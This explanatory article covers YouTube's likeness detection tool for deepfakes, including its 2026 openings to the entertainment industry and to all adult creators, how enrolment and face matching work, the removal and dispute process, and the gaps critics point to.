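# YouTube's deepfake detection tool and its opening to the public in 2026

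## What YouTube opened in April and May 2026, and to whom

Likeness detection is a tool for finding deepfakes on YouTube. To use it, a person verifies their identity and gives YouTube a short recording of their face. YouTube then searches newly uploaded videos for that face, shows the person any video in which AI may have made or altered it, and lets them ask for the video's removal. Until the spring of 2026, only creators who earned money on YouTube and a few test groups could use the tool. YouTube then announced wider access for the entertainment industry on April 21 and for all adult creators on May 15.

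A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. It is made by using AI to generate the whole scene or to put a new face or voice into existing footage. In February 2026 the Irish director Ruairí Robinson gave a two-sentence prompt to Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, and got a convincing clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise on a rooftop. The clip alarmed Hollywood, according to The Star's *YouTube offers deepfake detection to Hollywood* (2026), and the head of the Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade body, called on ByteDance to stop. Talent agencies were already looking for defences. In 2024 the Los Angeles Times, in *Hollywood celebs are scared of deepfakes*, reported on one that planned to use AI against such clips.

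### April 21: agencies and their clients

The first announcement, YouTube's blog post *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), extended the tool to talent agencies, management companies and the celebrities they represent. The agencies CAA (Creative Artists Agency), UTA and WME and the management firm Untitled had helped to adapt it. Celebrities can use the tool for free and do not need a YouTube channel. The channel exemption matters because creators reach the tool through their channel settings, and an actor or athlete may never have uploaded a video.

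YouTube executives described wider access in an interview with The Hollywood Reporter, a trade paper, saying that anyone "at high risk of having their likeness abused" could use the tool. Tubefilter, a news site about online video, relayed this on the same day in *YouTube cozies up to Hollywood by sharing its deepfake detector with studios* (2026). The site counted journalists, politicians, actors, musicians, creators and athletes in that group, and added that people who spot deepfakes of themselves can request access even without an active channel.

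Later coverage began to drop the word "high" from "high risk". EMARKETER's *YouTube opens AI deepfake detection tool to brands, talent* described the tool as open to anyone at risk of impersonation and included brands among the likely users, although brands have no faces to enrol. Chakraborty, in *YouTube Expands AI Deepfake Detection Tools to Hollywood Celebs*, kept "high risk" in one paragraph but soon afterwards wrote that YouTube had opened access to everyone at risk. Tubefilter's headline named the studios as recipients of the tool, but YouTube's post does not mention them.

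The missing word "high" matters because anyone with photographs online runs some risk of impersonation. Without it, the April announcement would have opened the tool to practically everybody, which YouTube did only in May. YouTube's post gives no test for high risk and no way to apply, so it is hard to say who qualified. Mary Ellen Coe, YouTube's chief business officer, spoke in the same interview of helping "public figures" to act before something bad happens, which favours a narrow reading. The safest account is that on April 21 agencies, managers and their clients became eligible, and other people in public life could ask for access.

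### May 15: every adult creator

YouTube made the second announcement on a Friday, on its forum for creators. It said it would expand likeness detection to all eligible creators over 18 "in the coming weeks", as quoted in PetaPixel's *YouTube Will Help You Find Videos Featuring Your AI Clone*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the post to Saturday, May 16, perhaps because of time zones, and reports that YouTube would extend access gradually, channel by channel.

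Before May, most creators had to belong to the YouTube Partner Program, through which channels earn money, to use the tool. Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators* explains that membership requires 1,000 followers and a minimum amount of viewing. In May, YouTube dropped that condition and added almost no new requirements in its place. YouTube spokesperson Jack Malon told The Verge that there are no specific requirements for who counts as a "creator", and that beginners would get the same protection as people who had been uploading for ten years.

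Engadget took Malon to mean that anyone can use the tool. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its ‘industry-first’ likeness detection tool* describes it as open to "all channel owners" over 18, which is closer to the rules because creators enrol through a channel. Someone who only watches YouTube would first have to set up a channel or become a manager of someone else's.

In May, YouTube opened its search for deepfakes to more people. Creators could already ask the company to take down an AI fake of their face or voice, as Amjad Hanif, its vice president of creator products, pointed out in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (September 2025). But they had to find the fake themselves, and The Star reported that prominent Americans had complained about how cumbersome it was to flag deepfakes and get them removed. A person who uses the new tool still files a privacy complaint,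 but starts from a list of videos that YouTube has found for them.

YouTube's tool is easy to confuse with SynthID Detector, another Google detection tool, which has been generally available since October 7, 2026. SynthID Detector checks a file for the watermarks that certain AI programs leave in their output (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). It can help show that AI made a video, but it does not search YouTube for anyone's face.

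### The conditions that remain

In the June 2026 version of its Help page, YouTube calls likeness detection experimental and says it is unavailable in some countries, which the page does not list. To set it up, a person must be over 18, be the owner or a manager of a channel, and submit a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. Channel editors can review matches and file complaints for an enrolled owner or manager, but cannot enrol themselves. If several people appear on one channel, each can enrol separately once the owner has made them managers under their own Google accounts.

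These conditions seem to have still applied in November. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), an overview dated November 13, gives the same age limit and channel role, and describes the tool as still experimental and unavailable in some countries. According to the Help page, people enrol on a computer, but Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reported in October that YouTube plans to let them enrol on a phone.

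In April YouTube told celebrities that they don't need a channel to use the tool, but the only way to enrol given on the Help page is through YouTube Studio, the dashboard for managing a channel. Presumably celebrities enrol through their agency or a contact at the company. If so, a schoolteacher whose pupils have made a deepfake of her has to open a channel to get the tool, though a film star doesn't.

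### How access widened from 2024

The two openings of 2026 came at the end of a rollout that had taken about a year and a half.

- December 2024: YouTube announced a partnership with CAA, which represents entertainers and athletes. In YouTube's *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency* the company planned to begin tests early the next year with award-winning actors and with players from the American basketball and football leagues. TheWrap's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection Access to Celebs, Talent Agencies* puts the tool's launch in this month, but what happened in December was the announcement.
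- April 9, 2025: YouTube named the first creators to test the tool. Rijo lists them as MrBeast, Mark Rober, Doctor Mike, Marques Brownlee, Flow Podcast and Estude Matemática. YouTube also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a US bill that would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's face and voice.
- October 21, 2025: The first members of the Partner Program got access. YouTube began with those who "may have the most immediate use for the tool" and promised it to all creators who earn money on the platform by January 2026, according to MacRumors (2025). TheWrap gives the size of the October group as 5,000.
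- March 10, 2026: YouTube started a pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists. It did not disclose how many took part or in which countries, as Rijo notes. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) adds that the company intended to admit any official, candidate or journalist later.

Headlines about the earlier stages also overstated who would get access. The Axios article of September 2025 has "all creators" in its title, but the expansion it describes was only for the Partner Program and was to take place over the following months. Creators outside the program had to wait until May 2026.

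### Why YouTube compares it with Content ID

YouTube introduced the tool to both politicians and Hollywood by comparing it with Content ID, its older system for copyright. Copyright owners give YouTube recordings of their music or video, and YouTube automatically checks uploads against them. When part of an upload matches, the owner's chosen policy determines whether YouTube blocks the video, runs advertising on it (sometimes sharing the income with the uploader), or leaves it alone and reports its viewing figures to the owner. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) explains that an owner can block a video in one country and earn from it in another. Diab, who runs YouTube's business dealings with the recording industry, writes in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that the company built Content ID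 nearly 20 years ago and that the system turned one of the industry's biggest worries into a source of income.

The comparison with Content ID works well for the search. In both cases, someone gives YouTube a reference and YouTube checks new uploads against it, so the person no longer has to hunt for copies. No Film School's *YouTube Just Expanded Its AI Deepfake Protection to All of Hollywood* goes further and describes the new tool as the same thing for human faces. The site had seen Content ID immediately flag a copyrighted song on its own channel.

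A face match gives the enrolled person less control than a copyright match gives a copyright owner. A copyright owner can tell YouTube in advance what to do with matches, and YouTube does it automatically. A face match only puts the video on a list. The enrolled person has to review it and decide whether to complain, and YouTube then decides whether the complaint succeeds. In March, YouTube warned in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that "detection does not guarantee removal" and promised to keep protecting parody and satire of powerful people. The enrolled person also cannot choose to take the advertising money instead, although Axios reported in March that YouTube was considering allowing it.

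A face match is also harder to interpret than a song match. When a video matches a record company's file, the uploader has usually copied something, but a video may match a person's face only because they were there when somebody filmed. YouTube says on its Help page that the tool may show people genuine footage of themselves, including clips from their own videos on other channels, and that its privacy rules give them no right to have such footage removed.

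The law also differs. Content ID helps YouTube handle takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US online copyright law. Likeness had no comparable federal framework when Axios compared the two in September 2025, and the NO FAKES Act was still a bill according to Rijo's November 2026 overview. So an enrolled person in the United States mostly relies on YouTube's privacy policy, while a record company could rely on a statute.

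### What people disagree about

YouTube's Hanif argues that people could already complain about a deepfake, but automatic searching lets them do so across a platform far too large for anyone to watch. Some critics think the tool offers too little protection. It searches only new uploads, and in May PPC Land called the lack of voice detection its most significant gap. YouTube began to close that gap for singers on December 4, 2026. The tool also doesn't search other platforms, though CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reported that TikTok launched a similar tool for public figures worldwide in November. Other critics think YouTube asks for too much in return, and TechRadar found creators unhappy about handing over a government ID. Another objection is that a likeness claim can completely block a video that is satire, news or an unaltered recording.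 A likeness claim is the restriction an uploader sees when someone asserts that a video uses their face or voice. It would be hard to satisfy all these critics, because matching voices and searching the whole archive would catch more deepfakes but also process more biometric data and probably flag more lawful videos.

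## How the tool matches a face and what follows a match

Ana, an invented example, runs a small cooking channel. Viewers tell her about a video in which she appears to praise a diet pill. She has never mentioned diet pills, so she decides to enrol in likeness detection in case there are more.

### Enrolment

YouTube lists the steps on its Help page. On a computer, Ana opens YouTube Studio, selects "Content detection" and then "Likeness", and agrees that YouTube may use biometric technology (software that recognises people by their physical features) to search for her. She also agrees to let YouTube process the sound of her videos, and YouTube may ask her for a voice recording later. In June 2026 YouTube was already asking for the audio permission, although the tool could match only faces.

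Next she submits a picture of a government-issued ID and records a short video of her face. According to Rijo, she records the video on her phone after scanning a QR code. The ID establishes who she is, which YouTube says helps prevent fraud and abuse. Without that check, a stalker could enrol with footage of Ana and receive a running list of videos in which she seems to appear. The recording gives YouTube the face to search for. If Ana later asks YouTube to remove a video, it may also show a still from the recording to the staff who review her request, so that they can recognise her.

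Verification takes up to five days, and YouTube confirms it by email. It can fail on a shared account because Google ties each account to the first person who completes its payment checks. If that was someone else, the name on the applicant's ID will not match, and the applicant will need their own account.

### How software compares two faces

YouTube uses Ana's material to build a likeness template, which it compares with the faces in new videos. Rijo describes the template as a mathematical representation of the face, derived from the selfie video alone. YouTube says it also uses the videos that the person has uploaded, including images of their face.

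YouTube has not published its matching method. It documents the inputs (the selfie video and the uploads) and the output (a list of matches), but not the network, the score or the threshold. Most modern face matching works as described below, and YouTube's probably does too, but that is an inference.

The software first finds a face in a picture, crops it and turns it upright. A neural network then converts the crop into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, often several hundred. The network represents the face by the direction of the whole vector, and a single number in the list rarely has a meaning such as "width of the nose". During training, engineers run the network on pictures of many people and adjust it until the vectors point in nearly the same direction for two pictures of one person and in different directions for pictures of different people. A well-trained network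 also does this for faces that were not in its training pictures, so engineers don't have to retrain it when Ana enrols.

To compare a face in a video with Ana's template, the software can calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For vectors *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each, the score is

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i^2}}$$

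The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a simplified example where vectors have only three numbers, Ana's template is (2, 1, 2) and the face in the diet-pill video gives (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each vector has a length of 3, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. The face of a passer-by in a holiday film gives (1, −2, 2), which scores 4/9, or about 0.44.

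A single photograph makes a poor reference because people turn their heads, age and put on glasses, which is presumably why YouTube uses a person's uploads as well as the selfie video. If so, someone with hundreds of videos gets a richer template than someone who opened a channel last week to enrol. YouTube promised beginners the same protection as people who have been uploading for ten years, but the same tool may work less well for them.

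### Where to set the threshold

The software decides that a face is Ana's if its score is at or above a set threshold. Suppose ten new videos arrive. Five are deepfakes of Ana, which score 0.91, 0.84, 0.76, 0.68 and 0.55. The lower scores might come from a blurred picture or a face in profile. The other five show strangers, who score 0.72, 0.61, 0.48, 0.33 and 0.20. The stranger who scores 0.72 looks a lot like Ana.

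| Threshold | Deepfakes of Ana found | Missed fakes | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

At a strict threshold of 0.80, Ana gets no videos of strangers, but the tool misses three of the five fakes. At 0.50, she gets all five fakes but also videos of two strangers. No threshold gets everything right, because the lookalike scores higher than two of the deepfakes. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a better network could separate the two groups of scores.

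YouTube receives over 20 million videos a day, according to *Nuevas reglas en la cultura digital* (Bruno, 2026). Strangers therefore outnumber deepfakes of Ana by far more than in this example, and even a rare error can produce many false matches.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Ana reviews every match before anything happens to the video, so a false match takes her a minute and doesn't affect the uploader unless she complains by mistake, whereas a missed fake may stay online for months. This is a reason to set the threshold lower than would be tolerable in a system that blocked videos automatically. YouTube has not disclosed its threshold, saying only that it is "still tuning the software". eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* cites the missing figures on accuracy and false positives as a reason to regard the tool as an alert system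 rather than a complete answer.

### One search, at upload

YouTube searches each newly uploaded video once and does not search videos posted before a person enrolled. *How to protect yourself from YouTube deepfakes* (Okumoko, 2026) says the tool scans "the platform" for AI-generated videos of a person's face, which a reader could easily take to include those older videos. Somebody posted the diet-pill video before Ana enrolled, so it will never appear on her list, and she has to report it by hand. If somebody uploads the same fake again next month, the copy counts as a new video and the tool can find it.

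To find Ana's face, the software has to check every face in a video, including those of children and of people who have never heard of the tool. YouTube says that it immediately discards the data on faces that match no enrolled person. This protects bystanders, but it also leaves YouTube with no stored data to compare with a template made later, so it would have to process all of last year's videos again to look for Ana in them.

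For the same reason, a fake that the tool misses at upload will probably remain undetected even if YouTube later improves the software. YouTube says an empty list is normal and means it has not detected unauthorised use of the person's face. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that no deepfakes exist, and YouTube asks enrolled people to manually report any they come across.

### Telling a deepfake from genuine footage

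A high score indicates that the face is probably Ana's, but not whether she was ever in front of the camera. Suppose another channel reposts a real clip from one of her cooking videos, and her face in it scores 0.97. Any threshold low enough to include the five deepfakes, which all score lower, will also include this clip. To tell them apart, YouTube needs a second test for alteration.

YouTube's descriptions differ on whether the tool tests videos for AI alteration as well as matching faces. On its Help page, YouTube says that the search identifies videos that "potentially contain the face" of an enrolled person, which describes only face matching. In its March announcement, YouTube said that the tool looks for a person's likeness "in AI-generated content", which implies that it separates AI-generated videos from the rest. YouTube also warns that enrolled people may see genuine footage of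 themselves, so either the tool has no test for alteration or the test makes mistakes.

The second explanation, that YouTube filters for alteration but does so imperfectly, is more likely. YouTube tells enrolled people that they may see few matches if altered videos of them are rare. If the tool only matched faces, a newsreader whose real broadcasts other channels repost every day would have a long list of matches even if nobody had ever made a deepfake of her.

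YouTube could draw on several kinds of evidence that a video is synthetic, though whether likeness detection uses any of them is not public. Uploaders must disclose realistic synthetic content. PPC Land (2026) reports that YouTube also labels some AI videos automatically by reading SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata, a standard record of how a file was made. Software can also look for flaws in the picture, such as a flicker at the edge of a swapped face. But scammers will not disclose their fakes, many generators leave no watermark, and the flaws are disappearing. Whitwam (2025), in *YouTube's likeness detection has arrived to help stop AI doppelgängers*, observed that early AI pictures had mutated hands, while newer ones are hard to tell from reality.

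Recognising Ana is in one respect easier than detecting a fake scene, because YouTube has a reference for her face but none for a scene that never took place. The boundary between real and altered content is also blurred. YouTube's privacy guidelines define altered or synthetic content as content that looks or sounds like a person but that someone has "significantly edited" or generated with AI. A face swap clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a real interview with a beauty filter does.

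Two tests in a row also miss more fakes than either would alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that face matching found 90 of every 100 deepfakes of Ana and the test for alteration recognised 80 percent of those. She would see only 72, so good face recognition does not guarantee good deepfake detection. YouTube could show her more of the fakes by relaxing the test for alteration, but she would then have to look through more genuine clips of herself.

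### Three choices for each match

Matches appear in the "For review" section of YouTube Studio. Ana can filter them by a video's views or by the uploading channel's subscribers, so she can deal first with the fakes likely to reach the most people. If her brother has enrolled on the same channel, YouTube shows the legal name of the person whose face was matched next to each video. Ana has three options for each match.

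- She can submit a likeness removal request, which asks YouTube to take the video down as a violation of its privacy rules.
- She can submit a copyright removal request if the video uses her own original material without permission. This is a legal request, and YouTube tells her first to consider exceptions such as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying.
- She can move the video to an archive. It disappears from her review list and stays live on YouTube, and she can still complain about it later.

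YouTube suggests the copyright option for the reposted cooking clip because its privacy rules do not cover genuine footage of this kind. This works for Ana because she films her own videos. An actor usually does not own the films they appear in, and a politician does not own a broadcaster's recording of a speech. When the tool matches real footage of them, they can often only archive the match.

When Ana requests the removal of a video that uses her likeness, YouTube fills in her legal name from her enrolment, and she supplies the other details. The form that people who have not enrolled can use, *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*, shows what YouTube wants to know. In the November 2025 version, complainants give the video's address and the times at which they appear, explain how AI or other means changed their appearance or actions, and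 describe themselves so that staff can tell them from anyone else on screen. They also declare a good-faith belief that the content is altered or synthetic and violates their privacy. They can lose their accounts if they file false complaints.

Each form has room for five videos, channels or comments, so if a swindler posts the diet-pill video fifty times, Ana will need ten forms to report every copy this way. With likeness detection, she doesn't have to search for new copies, but she still has to decide what to do about each match.

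YouTube emails her the outcome, and until then she can withdraw the request through a link in the confirmation email. She can also opt out of the tool. YouTube may take up to 24 hours to stop searching for her, and she then loses access to the list of matches.

### How YouTube judges a removal request

The privacy guidelines give six points that YouTube considers when somebody complains about an AI-generated or altered likeness:

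1. whether the content is altered or synthetic;
2. whether viewers are told that it is;
3. whether the person can be uniquely identified;
4. whether the content is realistic;
5. whether it contains parody, satire or other value to the public;
6. whether it shows a public figure or well-known person in "sensitive behavior", such as committing a crime, being violent, or endorsing a product or a political candidate.

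YouTube does not say how much weight it gives each factor, and it makes the final decision itself. Realism is the closest to a fixed requirement, because the guidelines say that content should show a realistic version of the person to qualify for removal. A crude cartoon of Ana would probably stay up.

A person is identifiable in a video if other people can recognise them. YouTube warns that someone who can spot themselves in a video may still not be identifiable to others, and that a fleeting image would probably not qualify. Face-matching software might well detect a face that appears in the background for half a second, so a correct match can fail this test even if the face is synthetic.

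The last two points can conflict. A sketch in which a fake senator robs a bank is satire, but it also shows a public figure committing a crime. The guidelines do not rank the two points, so the result depends on how YouTube's reviewers judge parody. The sixth point also leaves Ana's position unclear. She is complaining about a false endorsement, but the wording covers public figures and well-known people, and she is neither. Perhaps YouTube singled them out because videos about them more often have some public value, which makes an exception for harmful fakes more necessary. If so, Ana needs no special rule. Her complaint already meets the other conditions, since the video is synthetic and realistic, shows her recognisably, and is not a joke.

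For privacy complaints in general, YouTube also considers newsworthiness, consent and whether the information is already public. It normally accepts complaints only from the person concerned or someone entitled to act for them, such as a parent, guardian or legal representative. Ana's husband could not complain on his own behalf, and neither could a company whose logo appears behind her. Through the tool, however, her channel's managers and editors, whom YouTube treats as her authorised representatives, can do the work for her.

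### The uploader's side

The person who posted the video may first hear of the complaint through an email from YouTube. On the complaint form, YouTube promises to give uploaders a chance to remove or edit the content, but in its privacy guidelines it says only that it "may" do so, at its discretion. An uploader who gets the chance can cut out a passage or blur a face with the tools in YouTube Studio. Making the video private is not enough, because the uploader could make it public again. If the uploader deletes the video, YouTube closes the complaint. If the possible violation remains, YouTube reviews it.

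A likeness claim may also restrict or block the uploader's video. A video with several people in it can receive several claims, according to PPC Land, which draws on YouTube's Help article about likeness claims. The uploader can leave the claim in place or dispute it. An uploader facing a Content ID claim can also remove the copyrighted part or share the advertising income, so a copyright dispute more often ends with the video online and somebody earning from it.

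Labeling a video as AI-generated does not prevent a likeness claim, because a label does not mean that the person shown has consented. The label may still help when YouTube judges the complaint, since it is one of the six points in the privacy guidelines. Keeping a video private or unlisted does not prevent a claim either. For example, an advertising agency can receive one for an unlisted draft that it uploaded for a client to approve.

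PPC Land's account does not make clear whether the block begins when somebody files a complaint or only after YouTube has upheld it. The timing matters a great deal to a comedian with a topical sketch, which might be out of date after a block of a few days. Social Media Today quotes YouTube as saying that a "valid claim" may lead to a restriction or block, which suggests but does not prove that YouTube assesses the claim first.

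In the same announcement, published on August 19, 2026, YouTube says that likeness claims do not lead to strikes, the formal penalties that can end with YouTube closing a channel. It also says that a claim will not affect the channel's "overall standing, health, or features". Social Media Today thought this would reassure creators who fear malicious claims. But in its privacy guidelines, YouTube tells people not to upload another version of a removed video featuring the same people, and adds that it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy. An uploader who keeps reposting a fake could therefore still lose the account.

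Rijo dates likeness claims from August 2026, but they are older than that. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* already distinguished them from copyright claims in April and referred readers to a separate article about them. In August YouTube changed how uploaders see and contest them. It announced that it would rename the "Copyright" menu on a video's details page "Claims" and show both kinds there. It also announced four categories for disputing a likeness claim:

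- Explicit Consent, for an uploader with documented and verified permission to use the person's face or voice;
- Parody, Satire, or Public Interest, for a use that transforms the likeness for comedy or criticism, or that belongs to a news context;
- Content Not Altered or Made with AI, for an authentic and unedited recording;
- Claimed Content Doesn't Appear, for a video that does not contain the face or voice of the person named.

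Two of these categories correspond to the two ways the matching can go wrong. If the tool wrongly matches a lookalike to Ana and she complains without noticing the error, the uploader can answer that she does not appear in the video. If the tool flags a real interview and she claims it is fake, the uploader can answer that nobody altered it. An uploader who relies on consent or parody can accept that the video is a deepfake of Ana and still argue that it may stay up.

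Some videos don't clearly fit any of the categories. A documentary maker might use AI to brighten a genuine interview and remove background noise. The recording would still be authentic but no longer unedited, and the film may not be parody or news. Social Media Today expects that uses outside the four categories will probably be restricted. YouTube did not say when the categories would become available or how long a review would take, according to PPC Land.

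The August changes also affect the complainant's privacy. YouTube said that the details page would show who filed a likeness claim and whose likeness the system had detected. But YouTube promised on its November 2025 complaint form never to give the uploader the complainant's name without consent, and its privacy guidelines contain a similar promise. Both statements can be true if YouTube asks people for consent before it names them, or if it shows only the name of an agency that filed for them. Otherwise, Ana would have to reveal her identity to whoever made the fake. Someone whose harasser doesn't know their legal name has good reason to check this before filing.

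### Phones and voices

In late September 2026, at its annual Made on YouTube event, the company announced mobile access and voice matching for the tool. Ana could already review her matches in a phone's browser in June. According to Stout, besides the planned enrolment by phone, the new version will alert her to matches and let her act on them on her phone. In Rijo's overview of November 13, the phone was still used only to record the selfie video, so the change had probably not reached everyone by then.

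News reports disagreed about whether voice matching had started. Bruno's headline presented YouTube as already introducing face and voice detection, but the article used the future tense. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, also treated voice detection as already added. Stout wrote that detection of speaking voices was due later in 2026.

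YouTube's own pages support Stout. In June the company said on its Help page that the tool matched only faces and that it was working to add audio in 2026. On December 4, in the announcement about singers, Diab wrote that YouTube had begun to give musicians and their representatives a tool that recognises singing voices. It searches for AI imitations of participating artists, who then decide whether to ask for removal. Matching for speaking voices is still only planned, so Ana, who talks while she cooks but does not sing, cannot yet use voice matching.

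The planned feature may also do less than its name suggests, because Macdonald and Stout both describe voice as a way to make matches more accurate, not as something the tool would search for on its own. Software can turn a voice into a vector and score it much as it does a face. If YouTube averaged the two scores and kept a threshold of 0.65, the blurred deepfake of Ana with a face score of 0.55 might have a voice score of 0.85. It would then average 0.70 and would now appear on her list. The lookalike with a face score of 0.72 and a voice score of 0.20 would average 0.46 and drop off the list.

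Averaging would also create new errors. A deepfake with Ana's face and somebody else's voice might score 0.84 for the face and 0.20 for the voice. Face matching alone would find it, but averaging lowers the score to 0.52. YouTube could avoid this by showing her any video in which either score is high, but that would produce more false matches. Neither method would help separate deepfakes from genuine clips, because in a real recording both the face and the voice are hers.

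If YouTube uses voice only to confirm a face match, the tool will still miss a cloned voice over a slideshow or a drawing, because there is no face to match. Ana can already complain about such a video under the privacy rules, which cover imitations of a voice as well as a face, but she has to find it herself.

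## How much protection it gives: YouTube's case and the reply that it is too little

YouTube built likeness detection so that people would not have to search for deepfakes of themselves. Since July 2024, people have been able to request the removal of AI content that simulates their face or voice, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube extends deepfake detection tool access to celebrities and talent agencies*. But a complaint must include the video's address, so someone has to find the video first. People upload over 20 million videos a day, and checking one day's uploads at one second each would take 231 days. Hanif told Axios that automatic search is meant to "scale" the older right to complain.

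The tool also searches at upload, so it can find a fake that hardly anyone has watched. Ana heard about the diet-pill video because it had already reached her viewers. For a politician, early detection may matter more than eventual removal, since voters who see a fake confession the day before an election may not see the correction until after they vote. Leslie Miller, YouTube's vice president for government affairs and public policy, told Axios that people in civic life are especially likely to be impersonated with AI.

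However, an early match does not by itself take a video down. Justine Ryst, who runs YouTube in France, has said that automated systems detect 97 percent of the content YouTube removes for breaking its rules, and more than 95 percent of that before it has ten views. Puremédias' *Un enjeu vital pour nous* (2026) gives these figures while discussing deepfakes, but they cover YouTube's rules in general. With likeness detection, a video stays up at least until the enrolled person complains, so a fake that the software finds at its first view can have 50,000 views by the time anyone opens the list of matches.

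### Why the agencies backed it

Jason Newman of Untitled, the management firm that helped to adapt the tool, told The Hollywood Reporter that YouTube was right to provide it "at no cost to the talent". "Their real estate is their face," he added. The comparison with property fits the agencies' business, because they negotiate clients' film roles and product endorsements, normally for a share of the fee, and a free imitation can undercut both kinds of deal.

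The Seedance clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise showed how easy such imitations had become to make. Robinson made several more, including one in which Pitt fights a "zombie ninja" and another in which he and Cruise take on a robot. The first clip appeared two months before the agencies got access to YouTube's tool, and it made the need for the tool clear. It cannot have prompted the project, which YouTube had started with CAA more than a year before the clip appeared.

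The clip of Pitt and Cruise also shows what a face search adds for actors. Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, accused ByteDance of disregarding copyright law. But copyright mainly helps whoever owns a film, and Pitt and Cruise seldom own theirs. If they enrolled, the tool could use their faces to find new uploads of the clip, whoever owned the footage. YouTube would then have to weigh the clip's realistic depiction of two famous men being violent, which counts towards removal, against any value it had as satire.

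Scam advertisements do more direct damage. In October 2023 Tom Hanks warned his Instagram followers about a video that used an AI version of him to promote a dental plan. Scammers who buy advertising don't need the video to become popular, because they pay for viewers. Viewers who believe it may lose their savings, and the actor loses some of the trust that makes a real endorsement worth paying for. YouTube promises on its Help page to search newly uploaded videos, but doesn't say whether that includes videos uploaded as advertisements.

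Alon Yamin, chief executive of the AI detection company Copyleaks, told the news agency AFP that detection won't eliminate deepfakes but can significantly reduce their reach if the software is highly accurate and the platform takes fakes down quickly. Yamin's company sells detection, so he has an interest in promoting it, but his conditions are sensible. YouTube has published no figures showing whether its tool meets them.

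The agencies' support is good evidence that they find the tool useful, but weak evidence of how many fakes it catches. They helped design it, and Newman praised its price and the principle behind it. YouTube also had its own reasons to court them. Tubefilter described the April opening as an olive branch to an industry nervous about AI. The site pointed out that YouTube keeps releasing products that make deepfakes easier to produce and hosts much of the AI content that copies actors and filmmakers.

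### France Télévisions and the interview that never happened

Newsreaders are attractive targets because viewers are used to believing them. The French public broadcaster France Télévisions agreed in April 2026 to adopt the tool for its presenters, as PPC Land reports, and was testing it by June. Stéphane Sitbon Gomez, its deputy director general, described a video then circulating on many platforms in which the newsreader Laurent Delahousse quarrels with Bernard Arnault, the billionaire who runs the luxury group LVMH. The interview never took place. Sitbon Gomez said his staff were trying to get copies taken down while the video went viral, and that fakes had targeted all of the broadcaster's presenters on every platform.

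On YouTube, likeness detection could do part of that searching. Employees who search by title will miss a copy uploaded under another name, but a face search examines the images. It also uses Delahousse's own face as the reference, whereas Content ID would need a copy of the fake. If Arnault enrolled too, either man could complain about the fake.

Ryst promised more than this, saying that once a presenter had given permission, the system would be able to detect "all the deepfakes" posted on the platform. That same month, YouTube was still warning enrolled people on its Help page that the tool could miss fakes. Puremédias also describes the tool as protecting voices, which it did not yet do.

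Ryst described another measure that doesn't require enrolment. When YouTube can tell that someone has altered a public figure in a video, or made them appear to give a speech they never gave, it automatically adds a notice. The notice helps viewers who read it, but the video stays up.

### People and videos outside the search

Even a flawless face search would leave out many people who might need it. The age limit excludes a 16-year-old with a large channel, although classmates can make a deepfake of a teenager as easily as of an adult. A parent can file a complaint for the child, but only after somebody finds the video.

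TikTok has a stricter written rule. Its *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, as it stood in May 2024, bans AI-generated content that shows the likeness of anyone under 18, or of a private adult who has not given permission. The ban does not help families find fakes, but it means they don't have to argue over whether a fake is realistic enough or counts as parody, which YouTube would consider.

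The ID requirement excludes adults without a current document, and the name check could cause problems for adults who have changed their name since opening the account. People in countries where YouTube does not offer the tool can't enrol even with valid ID.

The tool requires a selfie video, so an estate cannot use it to find clips of a dead person on YouTube. People had used OpenAI's video app Sora to make many clips of dead stars such as Michael Jackson and Elvis Presley before the company announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

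For those who can enrol, the main gap is in timing. The search covers only uploads that appear after YouTube has processed the enrolment, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*. Many people will first think of the tool when someone has just faked them, so the search will miss the video that alarmed them. Verification can take five days, so it will also miss copies posted in the meantime, when a fresh fake may be spreading fastest. People who enrolled long before they were faked, such as a film star whose agent saw the risk coming, get the full benefit. A schoolteacher has little reason to expect a deepfake and so to enrol in advance.

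When someone enrols, YouTube could narrow this gap without reprocessing its whole archive by searching only the older videos that already carry an AI label. But that search would find openly labelled parodies and miss most scams.

For nearly all of these gaps, YouTube points to its ordinary complaint form, which requires no enrolment and also covers old videos and cloned voices. Almost everyone the tool leaves out can therefore still ask YouTube to remove a video.

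This answer is hard to reconcile with the argument from scale. If people could find deepfakes of themselves by hand, YouTube would have had little reason to build an automatic search, yet people who can't enrol still have to search by hand. The form works best for popular fakes, since someone is likely to tell the victim about them, as Ana's viewers did. It works badly for new fakes with few views, when the tool is most useful, and it does nothing about copies on other sites.

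### The work that remains

Reviewing matches takes time. If a well-known presenter got 30 a day and spent a minute on each, that would take about 180 hours a year, not counting complaints. The phone alerts that YouTube plans could help the presenter respond sooner, but the presenter would still have to judge every video.

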